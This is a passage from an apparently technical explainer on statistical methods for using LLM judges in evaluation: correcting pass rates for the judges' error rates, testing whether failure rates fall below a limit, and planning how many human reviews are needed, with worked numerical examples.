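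In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Later work shows that the limit depends on having to estimate C and W. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analysed the ideal case in which both rates are known exactly. Each human label is then worth

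1 + φ² × (number of items with only a judge verdict)/(number of human-labelled items)

direct labels, which keeps growing as the judge reads more items. With 1,000 labels and 10,000 further verdicts, the running example would reach 4.7. Nobody knows C and W exactly, but this suggests that a large, older set of labels could take us past the factor of two if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

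### When we only know a range for C and W

Sometimes all we have is a plausible range for each error rate. Suppose C is between 30% and 50%, W is between 2% and 4%, and the judge accepts 91.3%. The lowest acceptable share comes from the highest C and the lowest W:

(0.913 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 86.0%.

The opposite combination gives 92.9%. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the accepted share, which is small when many items are judged.

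Shen and colleagues use ranges for C and W to improve an estimate that also uses human labels. Their method finds the pass rate, C and W that best fit all the human and judge verdicts together, while keeping C and W within those ranges. In their experiments, the ranges were 75% intervals calculated from the same human labels, so the method still needed those labels. The resulting estimate is less variable but slightly biased.

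On comment-moderation and response-safety data, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

Wrong bounds bias the corrected pass rate, and more data won't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed W causes more bias than an equal error in C. With 10% failures, it causes nine times as much.

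### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

A release decision may only require evidence that the share of unacceptable outputs is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the limit instead of the pass rate. They treat a failure as the positive class, so their true-positive rate is 1 − C and their false-positive rate is W. The test has three steps:

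1. Calculate the share of items the judge would reject if the failure rate were exactly at the limit L. This is L(1 − C) + (1 − L)W.
2. Subtract an allowance for the uncertainty in C, in W and in the judge's rejection rate. For a 5% risk of passing a system that is at the limit, the allowance is 1.645 standard errors.
3. Pass the system only if the judge rejects less than the result.

For the running example and a limit of 13%, the first step gives 0.13 × 0.60 + 0.87 × 0.03, or 10.4%. With 1,000 labelled items and 10,000 judged ones, the allowance is 1.4 points, so the system passes if the judge rejects less than 9.0%. The judge rejects 8.7%, so the system passes.

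The lowest failure-rate limit this system could pass is about 12.5%. Using only the 1,000 human labels, the same test would pass it at a limit of 11.7%, so the judge has not helped here either. If we treated all the judge's verdicts as correct, the system would pass at a limit of 9.2%, which is wrong because its true failure rate is 10%.

Feng and colleagues derive when the adjusted test is more likely than a test using human labels alone to pass a system that should pass. For a failure rate close to the limit, their condition again amounts to a φ above 0.71. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, the adjusted test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI were usually stronger still, but the adjusted test has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem.

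The paper describes the 5% risk as guaranteed for finite samples, but its theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor with very few labels or very rare failures. They also advise using separate data to choose the judge.

### Planning the number of human reviews

If the labelled items will be a random sample of the judged ones, we can calculate in advance how many human reviews the judge will save. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from n*, the number of reviews we would need without a judge. If the judge reads N items in total, and R² is the squared correlation between its ratings and the human ones, the number of reviews needed is

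n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

For accept or reject verdicts, R² equals φ². The formula assumes an estimator, such as PPI++, that combines the human labels with the judge's predictions. It does not apply to the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Suppose we would need 200 human reviews without a judge. With a judge whose R² is 0.7 and 2,000 judged items, 65 reviews are enough. If we do 100 reviews instead, that judge needs to read only 400 items. The judge in the running example has an R² of 0.37, so with 2,000 judged items we would need about 130 reviews.

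The number of reviews can't fall below n*(1 − R²), however many items the judge reads. Dorner and colleagues found the same limit. With an R² of 0.7, the minimum is 60 reviews, so judging more than 2,000 items would save at most five more reviews. When a judge is weaker than the model it evaluates, R² is at most 0.5 under their condition, so at least 100 of the 200 reviews are still needed.

The plan depends on an R² estimated from a pilot. If we assume 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews will be worth about 126 reviews instead of 200. Planning with a value near the lower end of the pilot's confidence interval is therefore safer.

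Dividing reviews unevenly between groups of items usually saves fewer reviews than using a better judge. For two groups of 500 items, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, matching the precision of 200 direct reviews takes at least 94 reviews, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101. A badly chosen split can take many more, such as 195 with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second.
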